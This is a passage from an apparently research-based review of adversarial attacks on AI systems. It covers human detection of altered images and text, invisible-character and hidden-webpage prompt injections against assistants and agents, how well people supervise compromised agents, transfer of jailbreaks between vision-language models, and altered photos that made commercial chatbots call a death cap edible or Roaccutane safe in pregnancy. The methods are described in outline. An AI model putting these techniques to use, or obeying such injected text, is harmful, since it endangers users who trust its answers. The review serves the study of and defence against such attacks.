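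That second figure is less impressive than it sounds. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that a participant needed to match the machine on only two of the 48 pictures to count as better than chance. Under this scoring, even blindfolded participants would have reached 45 percent agreement. The average participant matched the machine on about 10 percent of the pictures, compared with 2 percent for guessing. For the altered digits, average agreement was 16 percent, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

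Dujmović and colleagues then repeated the test on ten of the abstract pictures, with harder alternatives. The network had labelled one picture, which contained a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. The orange colour helped people choose that label when the other choices were random, but not when they were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People agreed with the network on 49.8 percent of the pictures when the alternatives were random and 28.5 percent when they were harder, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

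Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. A classifier's output can't show this difference because it is only a label. The participants in their experiments also knew that the machine's answer was surprising, but a driver passing a road sign with adversarial markings has no such warning. The experiments suggest that a suspicious person can sometimes guess what a visible pattern is for, but not that people would guess it in ordinary use.

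Zhou and Firestone did not test tiny changes spread over every pixel, and they doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda picture altered to make a network report one. But they conjectured that an attack that is visible, works from many angles and carries over between capable models will also tend to look like its target to people. If so, an attacker would have to choose between a reliable attack and an inconspicuous one. The evidence for this is weak so far. Dujmović and colleagues found that people's agreement with the networks stayed low and variable even for pictures that fooled several networks at once.

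### Altered wording

Attackers can't change a word by an invisibly small amount, so they look for replacements that keep the meaning and sound natural. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge texts produced by nine methods of doing this. The texts were film and service reviews, and each altered review had caused the language model DistilBERT to classify a negative review as positive, or the reverse.

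Each participant first saw five altered reviews mixed with five different originals. They said whether each review was positive or negative, whether a computer had altered it and, if so, which words had changed. They flagged 60.3 percent of the altered reviews as computer-altered, along with 21.4 percent of the originals. In the altered reviews they flagged, they found 45 percent of the changed words. In a separate test where they knew how many words had changed, they found 52 percent.

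Many of the alterations also changed what the text meant to people. Participants labeled 88.8 percent of the original reviews correctly, but only 71.9 percent of the altered ones. For two of the nine attack methods the figure was 55.4 percent, close to guessing. In those cases the attack had often turned a negative review into one that people could not clearly read as negative, so there was no longer a clearly negative review for the model to miss. Such attacks are of little use for spreading abuse or false news, because the text has to persuade human readers after it gets past the filter.

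The results are therefore evidence against the claim that this kind of attack is invisible. Detection was easier than in ordinary reading, though, because participants read at the start of the questionnaire that a program might have replaced some of the words. The false alarms would also be a problem for a human moderator. If 10 in every 1,000 reviews were altered, a moderator with the same error rates would catch about 6 of them and wrongly suspect about 212 genuine ones.

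Dyrmishi and colleagues used only English reviews of at most 50 words. Their methods of altering the reviews are also several years old, and a current language model could probably find more natural replacements. Participants were less suspicious of clear writing. They suspected 86.8 percent of the altered reviews they found least clear but only 25.5 percent of those they found very clear.

### Text that people are never shown

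An attacker doesn't have to make instructions sound natural if they are written in characters that take up no space on the screen. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested whether five language models follow such instructions: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. All five are older than today's best models.

Each test contained a visible trivia question and an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Graves encoded the instruction in two ways and varied how much help the model received. In some tests, the model could run Python code, which makes decoding easy. In some, the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, included a hint that either named the characters concealing an instruction or gave the full rules for decoding them. The study covered 8,308 outputs, and an output counted as following the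 hidden instruction only if it gave the hidden answer alone.

| Help given to the model | Outputs that followed the hidden instruction |
|---|---|
| No tool and no hint | At most 1.1% for any model |
| Tool but no hint | 0 to 11% |
| No tool, averaged over all levels of hint | 0.1 to 16.9%, depending on the model |
| Tool and hint, in the most susceptible combinations | 98 to 100% |

The highest figures mainly measure whether a model can decode the text. An attacker who plants text in a web page normally has no access to the system prompt, so they cannot supply the hint. A model that finds decoding rules in the system prompt also has some reason to think its developer wants the message decoded. The hidden instruction was harmless, since it only asked for a different answer to a trivia question. Graves likewise treats the results with hints as a measure of capability and those without as a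 measure of spontaneous susceptibility.

The higher figures are more relevant to systems in which an outsider can influence the surrounding instructions, for example by writing the description of a tool that the model uses. An attacker could also put the decoding rules in the document, but a person could then read them unless the attacker hid them too. Even the 11 percent figure without hints is too high for a developer to ignore when the model can run code.

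The models also differed in ways that would complicate an attack. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70 percent of the instructions in one encoding and almost none in a second. Claude Opus 4 followed only 48 to 68 percent in the first encoding but all of them in the second. Adding a command to ignore all previous instructions made both models less likely to comply but made Claude Sonnet 4 more likely to.

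Since a program can find such characters, Graves recommends removing suspicious sequences before the text reaches the model. Deleting every zero-width character would be too crude, because some Indian scripts and many emoji need them. Even so, these attacks are a clear counterexample to the strong form of the first claim, that no program can tell an attacked input from a normal one.

Other hidden text needs no decoding. A web page can contain ordinary sentences that the browser does not display, and software that extracts the page's text for a model may include them. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, demonstrated this in September 2026 with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions for AI assistants, five hidden and one visible, including instructions to email private files to an outside address and to tell the user that a £52 subscription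 was free.

Four of the six instructions reached the model as ordinary page text. Saxton asked about the bins in three ways, one of them through an agent that could run commands and send email. Each time the system gave the correct price, listed the four instructions as untrusted and did not carry them out. Afterwards Saxton checked for new files, tasks, agents and sent mail, and found none. A user would have learned more about the attack from the assistant's answer than from reading the page.

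*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a less clear-cut result from November 2026. Claude and OpenAI's Codex each received a PDF of an algebra quiz with five printed questions and an optional challenge. The file's text layer, which software can read but which is not visible on the page, contained a sixth question. Both assistants solved it and mentioned that it was not on the printed page. They ignored other hidden requests, including one to identify themselves.

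The sixth question was harmless, but it changed how much work the assistants did, perhaps because it resembled the task they already had. Howard ran each assistant once on the altered quiz and once on a clean copy, so this single demonstration gives no failure rate. In both demonstrations the user learned of the hidden text because the assistant reported it, whereas a real attacker would also try to keep the user from finding out.

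### People who supervise agents

When an agent reads email or browses the web, the attack may be visible on the screen while the user is doing something else. *VPI-Bench* (2025), a set of tests in which agents encounter malicious on-screen messages and pop-ups, assumes that nobody is watching, but acknowledges that real users might see the messages and step in. How often they would do so depends much more on their attention than on their eyesight.

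In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues tested 303 people working with compromised agents. Each person did three of nine realistic office or everyday tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Five of the nine attacks were indirect prompt injections, and the others tampered with the agent's memory or tools. In earlier trials the attacks had worked on GPT-4o 98.9 percent of the time, so nearly all participants should have met a successful attack.

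The participants did not know that the study was about security. Afterwards the experimenters asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. By that count, 8.6 percent noticed something with a single disclaimer at the start, 20 percent with a reminder beside every answer, and 25 percent with an alert that interrupted the work. Li and colleagues report that only 2.7 percent identified the attack.

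The alerts helped most when the result was easy to check. They raised the rate from 6.3 to 40 percent for a cover letter and from 9.8 to 50 percent for a web search, but only from 9.3 to 15 percent for email. The alerts appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real product would need a way to recognise such output. Some people who missed the attack took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected and trusted it more.

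The exact percentages deserve some caution. The text describes three groups of about 100 people, but the tables give groups of 183, 60 and 60. One table also counts 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 percent, as having perceived an attack, which probably means at least once in three tasks. All three groups worked with compromised agents, so the study has no baseline for how often people report something odd when nothing is wrong. It still seems unlikely that most people noticed, but the study is better evidence of low awareness in general than of any particular rate.

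Studies of related problems have similar findings. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, had people watch an agent use websites designed to manipulate visitors, for instance with pre-ticked boxes. The agent avoided more of the tricks when supervised than when alone, but supervising it narrowed people's attention and added to their mental workload. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made errors with no visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident when they missed these errors, and some misread evidence of a defect that was in front of them. The study involved no attacker, but a successful attack can also give a user a plausible but wrong result.

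Many agents ask for permission before they take a risky step, but users can stop reading these requests if they appear before every action. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry.

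## Laboratory tests of transfer between models

To test transfer, researchers build an attack using one model, called the surrogate, then give the same input to other models that played no part in building it. They also need to know how often the attack works on the surrogate, since an attack that fails there has no effect to transfer. Finally, they need to know how often the other models misbehave without an attack.

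In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) retested an older jailbreak that combines a picture with added text. It drew harmful answers to 97.8 percent of the test requests on its surrogate, but it made five other vision-language models less likely to comply. Those models answered 20 percent of the requests on average under the attack, and 40.6 percent with no attack. Without the unattacked figure, the 20 percent would have looked like modest transfer.

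Some experimenters avoid this problem by counting only the inputs that a target handled correctly before the attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) instead count every error in their benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. One of their targets, a network trained to resist attacks, got between 40 and 44 percent of the pictures wrong under many different attacks, although the same attacks varied widely in their success on other networks. It would probably have got most of those pictures wrong without any attack.

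The benchmark also shows that transfer depends heavily on the attack method. Wang and colleagues built attacks on a single ResNet-50 network, with a budget of 16 steps out of 255, and tried them on seven other ordinary classifiers. A basic attack fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6 percent of 1,000 pictures, but the other seven on an average of only 19.6 percent. The strongest attack fooled the other seven on an average of 96.5 percent.

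Those tests counted any wrong label as a success. When the attacker needed one particular wrong label, the strongest attack's average success rate on the seven networks dropped to 23.7 percent. Another method reached 77.6 percent, but it stayed below 3 percent against four of the five defences in the benchmark. A transfer rate therefore applies to a combination of surrogate, attack, target and goal, and is weak evidence about any one of them alone.

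Wang and colleagues also found that many newer attacks do no better than older ones. The newer attacks had seemed better because their inventors compared them with weak attacks. Some published success rates come from images whose pixel values are too precise to store in an ordinary image file.

### From image classifiers to vision-language models

In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues showed that attacks could carry over between classifiers with different designs or training data. In the same year, Yanpei Liu and colleagues began building attacks on several surrogate models at once, using them as stand-ins for the target. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open language models to find strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, also jailbroke commercial chatbots such as GPT-4 and Bard. However, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*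 (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 models and found very little transfer of image jailbreaks.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for universal jailbreaks, single pictures that work with any harmful request. They found partial transfer between models that started from identical parameters when one had only received more training. They found none when one model had learned to handle pictures in one stage of training and the other in two. This suggested that the connection between a model's image component and its language model matters for transfer.

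### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

Gupta and colleagues, including Schaeffer, tried to explain this failure. They gave the proof described earlier, which separates attacks on the input from attacks on the internal representation, and ran experiments on three kinds of model.

The researchers first trained ten image classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10, varying only the random seed. Each reached about 95 percent accuracy. They then took 20 pictures from one class and searched for a single change that would move all 20 into another chosen class. Some attacks changed the pictures, and others changed the numbers at one of four layers inside the network.

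The attacks on the pictures worked about as well on new networks as on the source network, or slightly less well. The attacks on internal layers worked on the source but much less often on other networks. Attacks on the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks had not diverged much by that layer. A larger budget strengthened the attacks on the source but did not improve transfer. Building an attack on up to seven networks instead of one made little difference.

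Transferring between ten copies of one design is an easy test for attacks on the input, though. The changes were also large. The smallest budget was 0.25, about eight times the common budget of 8/255 if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do. The experiment therefore supports the distinction between inputs and representations but provides little evidence about changes that people would not notice.

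A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it. Gupta and colleagues tuned 80 such lists directly, without using words, until the model complied with harmful requests. They did this for eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, then inserted the tuned lists into other models that use lists of the same length. GPT-4.1-mini scored how helpful and harmful the answers were, and the researchers compared each score with the same model's score without the attack. Most of the transferred lists did not increase the score.

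The attack's results varied a great deal over five runs, even on the models it was built for, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude. Among closely related Llama versions, many of the tuned lists worked as well on the other versions as on the source, so the method can transfer. But an attacker who can only type text into a chatbot cannot insert such lists, so these experiments are better evidence about the theory than about a practical threat.

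The third set of experiments used 16 vision-language models from Prismatic, a suite of research models that each join an image encoder to a language model. Gupta and colleagues built text jailbreaks on two models at a time and tried them on the other 14. A single attack's success rate on those 14 ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Success tended to be higher when the target's language model came from the same family as the source's. Sharing an image encoder made little or no difference, which is unsurprising because the experiments used no images.

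Image jailbreaks, by contrast, had barely transferred within the same suite, even when researchers built them on eight models at once. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues skipped the component that converts a picture into numbers for the language model and tuned those numbers directly. These attacks did transfer, so the component appears to have stopped the ordinary image attacks from transferring.

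Javier Rando and colleagues had also found poor transfer between Chameleon models, which have no separate converter. Gupta and colleagues suspect that these models also represent pictures in incompatible ways, but they did not test this.

### Pictures that do transfer

Gupta and colleagues noted that other researchers had already made pictures that transferred between vision-language models. Those attacks may have transferred more easily because some of the pictures had recognisable content, some were designed only to elicit toxic language in general, and some were made for a single request. Cui and colleagues attempted the harder task with UltraBreak, a method that produces one picture for use with any harmful request.

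They built the picture on Qwen2-VL-7B and tried it on five other open models. The attack raised the five models' rate of compliance from 6 to 52.2 percent on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and from 40.6 to 71.1 percent on another set, SafeBench.

The picture comes with text that tells the model how to begin its answer, so the words might be responsible for some of the increase. Cui and colleagues checked this on four of the five models by leaving out the picture:

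| Model | AdvBench requests answered with no attack | With the text alone | With the text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

The words accounted for nearly all of the effect on LLaVA. The picture made a large difference on the other three models, which is good evidence that universal image jailbreaks can transfer. The effect was smaller on three low-cost commercial models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), where the average rate rose from 20 to 32.3 percent on a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones.

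This result is consistent with that of Schaeffer and colleagues, who reported only that they had failed to find such pictures. The results probably differ because UltraBreak limits how far the picture can depend on fine details of the surrogate. When Cui and colleagues removed those limits, the picture's success rate on the surrogate rose from 81.6 to 89.8 percent on SafeBench, but its success rate on four other models fell from 71.8 to 52 percent. High success on the surrogate can therefore be a sign that an attack fits that model too closely to work elsewhere.

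The limits also caused patterns resembling letters to appear in the picture. Cui and colleagues suggest that many models respond to these patterns because they have all learned to read text in images. The picture starts from random pixels instead of a photograph, and nothing keeps it inconspicuous. A user attempting a jailbreak does not need it to be, but the result is therefore not evidence that an attack can both transfer between models and be hard to notice.

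Attackers have had more success making models misdescribe a picture. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, compared seven attacks on 24 models, including GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, which newer versions have since replaced. Each attack altered a picture so that a model would describe a different scene, such as a market. An attempt succeeded if a language model rated the similarity between the description of the altered picture and the description of the intended scene above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

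Nie and colleagues used three open versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to build an attack. It succeeded 77.1 percent of the time on average across ten commercial and other leading models, including 77.2 percent on GPT 5.4, 81.6 percent on Claude 4.6 and 80.9 percent on Gemini 3.1. Two older attacks that used the same three versions of CLIP averaged 36.2 and 44 percent. The two weakest attacks averaged 2.1 and 0.6 percent, so descriptions seldom match by chance.

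The same attack worked in a test of image moderation. It cut the share of unsafe pictures that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3 to 9.1 percent, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7 to 1 percent. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. The attack made GPT-5.5 misdescribe 64 percent of pictures with no reasoning and 70 percent with high reasoning effort.

These results come closest to the strong form of the transfer claim, but they depend on fairly large changes. On six of the leading models, average success was 81.4 percent with a budget of 16 steps, 67.3 percent with 12 and 47.7 percent with 8. An attacker who wants a less visible change must accept a lower chance of success. Descriptions that match the intended scene only partly also count as successes under the threshold of 0.5.

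The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that pictures generally act like changes to a model's internal representation, because the same altered pictures misled most of the 24 models, which presumably convert pictures in many different ways. The attacker's goal may explain some of the difference. If an altered picture resembles a market to many image encoders, each model will describe a market just by working normally. A jailbreak must also overcome the model's training to refuse.

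### Shared parts, shared training and the choice of surrogate

Transfer is more likely when the surrogate and the target have parts or training in common. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured this in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, using programs that try to tell manipulated or generated faces from genuine ones. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones (the main network design), two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on a face recognition task) and five sets of deepfakes.

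They then altered 2,000 fake images, by up to 8 steps per pixel, to make each detector in turn accept them as genuine. They did this with two attacks, AutoAttack and a second one designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise, and tried the results on the other 59 detectors. To separate the factors, they compared pairs of detectors that matched in one respect with pairs that did not, while holding the others fixed. The table gives the increase in the success rate, in percentage points:

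| What the surrogate and target shared | AutoAttack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Deepfake training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family of designs, but not the exact backbone | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Every factor helped, but their order of importance depended on the attack. The effect of pretraining matters in practice because many developers start from the same public networks and train them further. An attacker who guesses which network a developer started from has a better surrogate, even without knowing about the later training.

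The tests on larger models fit this pattern. Gupta and colleagues' text attacks worked better on models with related language components. Across 24 models, Nie and colleagues recorded their highest rate, 95.5 percent, on LLaVA v1.6, whose image encoder is based on CLIP, like the surrogates.

How developers trained the surrogate also matters. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, studied adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples in order to resist them. They trained 36 image classifiers this way. For the transfer test they used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The budget was 16 steps, and the figures are the accuracy that the targets had left, so a lower number means a more successful attack:

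| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Without any attack, the 36 adversarially trained classifiers scored between 50 and 72 percent. They kept most of that accuracy against attacks built on ordinary surrogates, so a test using only those attacks would have made them look fairly robust. Attacks built on other adversarially trained models reduced their accuracy to 13.2 percent. However, the classifiers had been trained on changes of only 2 steps, so they had never learned to resist the larger changes used in the test.

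Awad and colleagues looked at which parts of a picture influenced the networks. In a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on the texture of the feathers and the background. They think that changes to whole-object features affect more models because more models use those features. A few example pictures are weak evidence for this explanation. But when amplified, the changes in Nie and colleagues' attack also contained outlines of the intended scene, and UltraBreak produced shapes like letters. These results fit Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that attacks which carry over to many models tend to look like their target, though only tests with people could confirm it.

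Wang and colleagues' benchmark provides stronger evidence that the surrogate's training matters. Fine-tuning the ResNet-50 surrogate before attacking it, without changing its design, raised the average success rate on the seven ordinary networks from 34.3 percent for a standard attack to 88.2 percent in the best case.

A low transfer rate may therefore mean that the experimenter chose a poor surrogate. In the deepfake tests, both attacks succeeded more than 99 percent of the time on the detectors they were built on. On the other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded an average of 7.2 percent of the time and the second attack 19.5 percent. A developer who saw only those averages might conclude that the detectors were hard to fool.

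Mamede and colleagues then pooled the surrogates, counting an image as a success if any of its altered versions fooled the target. The average success rate rose to 96.4 percent, and was still 64.5 percent after they excluded every surrogate that had the target's exact backbone or had been trained on all the deepfakes the target was trained on. These detectors were not especially good, and each came from a single training run, so the exact rates may not apply to better ones. Even so, the pooled rates were much higher than the averages for single surrogates.

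The pooled figure can mislead in the other direction because it gives the attacker many chances. The stricter rule left 30 or 40 surrogates for each target, so with two attacks there were 60 or 80 altered versions of every image. Sixty independent tries, each with a 1.7 percent chance of success, would also produce at least one success about 64 percent of the time. To achieve the pooled rate, an attacker would have to try all the versions on the target or know in advance which one would work. An attacker with one try and no feedback should expect a success rate closer to the 7 or 20 percent.

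## Tests of commercial products by outside researchers

Someone who asks a chatbot whether a photograph is genuine, or which of two watches to buy, may trust the answer and act on it without studying the picture. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested how an attacker could exploit that trust. They attacked six widely used models: GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer versions have since replaced most of them. The attacks did not rely on knowledge of the models' parameters, training or hidden instructions.

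### An honest answer about the wrong picture

Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of a death cap, one of the world's most poisonous mushrooms, so that a model would identify it as an edible oyster mushroom. In their demonstration, a user posted the photograph on the social network X and recommended the mushroom for soup. When a second user asked Grok, X's built-in assistant, to check the recommendation, Grok confirmed it.

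Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to tell the truth, but neither kind of training helps against this attack. The request was harmless, and Grok honestly reported what it perceived, although it was wrong about the mushroom. Zhang and colleagues call this "AI authority laundering", because the attacker's falsehood reaches the public as the judgement of a trusted system. The attack is more useful against a model with a reputation for honesty, because people are more likely to believe its answer.

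To make such a picture, the attacker chooses a second picture or a phrase as the target, then looks for a change within the budget ε that brings the first picture's internal representation as close as possible to the target's. Open versions of CLIP served as the surrogates, as in Nie and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose a basic method from 2016, usually with a budget of 8 steps out of 255.

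Even an attacker with complete control over what the model sees could not make an honest model with access to current news announce that a living celebrity had died, because no picture would make that a truthful answer. But the attacker could post a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, alter the accompanying image so that the model sees a particular billionaire, and ask who it is. The model would name that person, and readers would conclude that this was who had died. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this attack with Grok on X.

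### Events, people and purchases

The first large test used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the first Moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zhang and colleagues altered each photograph to match the phrase "fake news" and asked each model five times whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5 percent of its answers, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 47.5 percent, GPT 5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick in 67.5 percent each, and Grok 4.2 in 97.5 percent. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview, which replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro in this test, called them fake every time.

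Each figure comes from 40 answers about eight pictures, so replacing a few photographs could have changed it noticeably. Zhang and colleagues also give no corresponding rate for the unaltered photographs. It is probably low for events this famous, but chatbots do make mistakes about images even without an attack. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported in August that several chatbots had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online.

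The second large test used portraits of ten celebrities. Zhang and colleagues made nine altered versions of each portrait, each intended to make models mistake the person for a different one of the other nine. They then asked four models to name the person in each of the 90 pictures. They left out Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 because both refused to identify people in images.

| Model | Failed to name the true person | Named the intended person |
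|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

An answer that named nobody also counted as a failure to name the true person, so the attack was much better at hiding who was in a picture than at making a model name a specific person. It worked better between people of the same gender. It worked worst when it altered a man's portrait towards a woman's, succeeding 23 percent of the time. The test used only ten people, so differences in pose or camera angle could explain some of this.

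Poor transfer only partly explains the gap between the two columns. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four small open models whose image encoders they could inspect. At least 93 percent of their altered pictures received a description that no longer matched the original, but only 1.6 to 47 percent, depending on the model and the budget, received one that matched the intended picture. The second result is harder to achieve because the attacker needs a particular error out of the many a model can make.

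Zhang and colleagues' tests of shopping advice were smaller and often used a single pair of pictures. All the models recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one. After the researchers altered the picture of the $50 watch to resemble a Rolex, all the models recommended that watch instead. Given a screenshot of Amazon search results, ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, recommended a watch made of candy, whose picture the researchers had altered to resemble an Apple Watch. In other tests, altered pictures got past image filters and the safeguards of image generators in most attempts.

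The size of the change an attacker needed depended on the goal. With a budget of only 4 steps, Zhang and colleagues could make an Apple Watch resemble a toy closely enough that most models recommended a rival product. At the same budget, they almost never got the models to name the intended celebrity, which is harder than making one of two products look worse.

### Text, long answers and visible noise

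Attacks often failed when the image contained text, because the models could read it. Zhang and colleagues took screenshots of news articles and tried to make the models misidentify the person in the story. The attack failed on every model when they altered only the photograph, but worked on some when they altered the whole screenshot, including the text. Even then, when asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline, found the full article online and gave the right name.

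Medicine boxes also carry prominent text, and for these the researchers raised the budget to 32 steps, four times the usual one. They altered a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause major birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models then said in all five tries that the product was safe to take during pregnancy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. Elsayed and colleagues used an equally large budget for changes that were meant to be noticeable.

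Long answers sometimes exposed the attack. In the reverse of the Roaccutane test, Zhang and colleagues altered a box of the painkiller Tylenol to resemble Roaccutane, and Grok 4.2 wrongly warned that it could severely harm a baby. But its explanation named Roaccutane, which would puzzle anyone holding a box of Tylenol. In another test, Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes and praised their "Air Jordan styling". An attacker who writes the question can avoid such clues by asking for a one-sentence answer, but an attacker who only posts a picture cannot control what other people ask about it.

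Models sometimes avoided the error by refusing to answer. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to name the person in an altered article about a drug arrest. But when given an altered article about an actor's death, both gave the wrong name every time, although the text named the actor. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have refused in the first case because the article was about a crime.

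The researchers acknowledge that even at 4 or 8 steps, their attacks tend to leave faint features that an attentive viewer may see in a high-resolution picture. Some examples are barely noticeable and others fairly obvious. This is their own judgement, since they did not test viewers as the experiments on human perception did. They think these visible features may partly explain why the attacks transfer so well. When they started from random pixels and aimed for a phrase about a celebrity smoking, the result contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. This further supports Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that such attacks tend to look like their target.

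The models could also detect the noise. Zhang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a portrait of a woman beside a copy with noise added to make models identify it as a man, and it described two different people. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake. When asked which picture had been manipulated, all three models chose correctly and pointed to the noise, but they still did not identify the picture as a copy of the other. They had been told that one of the two was altered, and three models guessing at random would all be right one time in eight. The result therefore doesn't show that a model would report the manipulation unprompted, though it does suggest that the models had enough information to do so.

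### Hand-picked pictures and lower bounds

Zhang and colleagues chose their pictures and targets by hand because some combinations work better than others. They still call their success rates strict lower bounds, because they used a basic method and a real attacker could try many versions through a private account and publish only one that worked.

This is a good argument when a patient attacker can choose the picture. It is weaker when the attacker needs one particular photograph to look like one particular thing, because hand-picked pairs may be easier to attack. Nie and colleagues chose their target pictures at random, so their results give some idea of the difference. With a budget of 8 steps, their own attack made GPT 5.4 describe the intended scene in 52 percent of cases and Claude 4.6 in 40 percent. M-Attack, an older method, succeeded in 16 and 4 percent. The two studies measured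 success differently, but the results suggest that a simple attack on an arbitrary pair of pictures would usually fail at this budget.

Nie and colleagues also asked six commercial models questions about ordinary pictures and scored the answers with partial credit. Unlike the test of historical photographs, this one included a baseline, an average score of 60.7 percent on the original pictures. The average fell to 16.1 percent on pictures altered by up to 16 steps. The attacks therefore damage answers about specific details as well as captions, at least with changes of that size.

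Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, the company behind Grok, in February 2026. They had received no response by the time they published.

### Newer models

*Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest check on more recent models. In November 2026 the team tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon with pictures altered by up to 16 steps. They matched each class of object with another in advance, so they did not pick individual pairs that looked promising. They judged success in nearly the same way as Nie and colleagues, by comparing descriptions. The table gives the results of their strongest attack on two collections of photographs.

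| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50.7% | 36.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36.8% | 17.3% |

The weakness persists in newer models, but these figures don't show whether it has shrunk. Nie and colleagues reported higher figures, 77 to 82 percent, for the previous generation of models from the same three companies at the same budget. However, the two groups used different attacks and pictures, and such differences can matter more than the model. For example, an older attack called MPCAttack fooled the open model InternVL 3.5 in 85.1 percent of tests by Nie and colleagues but only 51.5 percent of tests by Shahgir and colleagues, who built the attack with fewer surrogates.

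The budget was also twice the one Zhang and colleagues normally used. When Shahgir and colleagues halved it to 8 steps in a test on open models, their success rate dropped from 69 to 25.4 percent. They did not report results with the smaller budget for the three commercial models, and they tested only short descriptions, with the models' reasoning switched off or set low. Their results therefore do not show how often a newer chatbot would call a real event fake or recommend the wrong watch.

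Most of these figures describe models answering a set question, whereas a consumer product may add hidden instructions, filters or web search. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (October 2026) tested altered pictures on the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. In one example, all three described a picture of a pizza as a scene with elephants. The examples show that such pictures can still fool the models after whatever processing the websites do, but five selected pairs of pictures are not enough to estimate a success rate.

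### Traffic signs and cars as sold

A car that fails to see a stop sign has been a standard example in policy papers such as Comiter's. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this danger on four unnamed 2023 and 2024 car models from leading brands. They printed patches meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from the car's camera. They made the patches with three published methods, using two different surrogate models for each. Not every car could read both kinds of sign, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign, method and surrogate.

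All the cars read the unaltered signs every time. The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, an overall success rate of 6.7 percent. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent in tests of transfer between models.

| Attack method | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
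|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack with the best published record never worked in these tests, so laboratory transfer rates were a poor guide even to which attack would do best. The two attacks that succeeded both made the same car miss the stop sign, but not the speed limit sign. The car's stop sign detection was more vulnerable than that of the research models.

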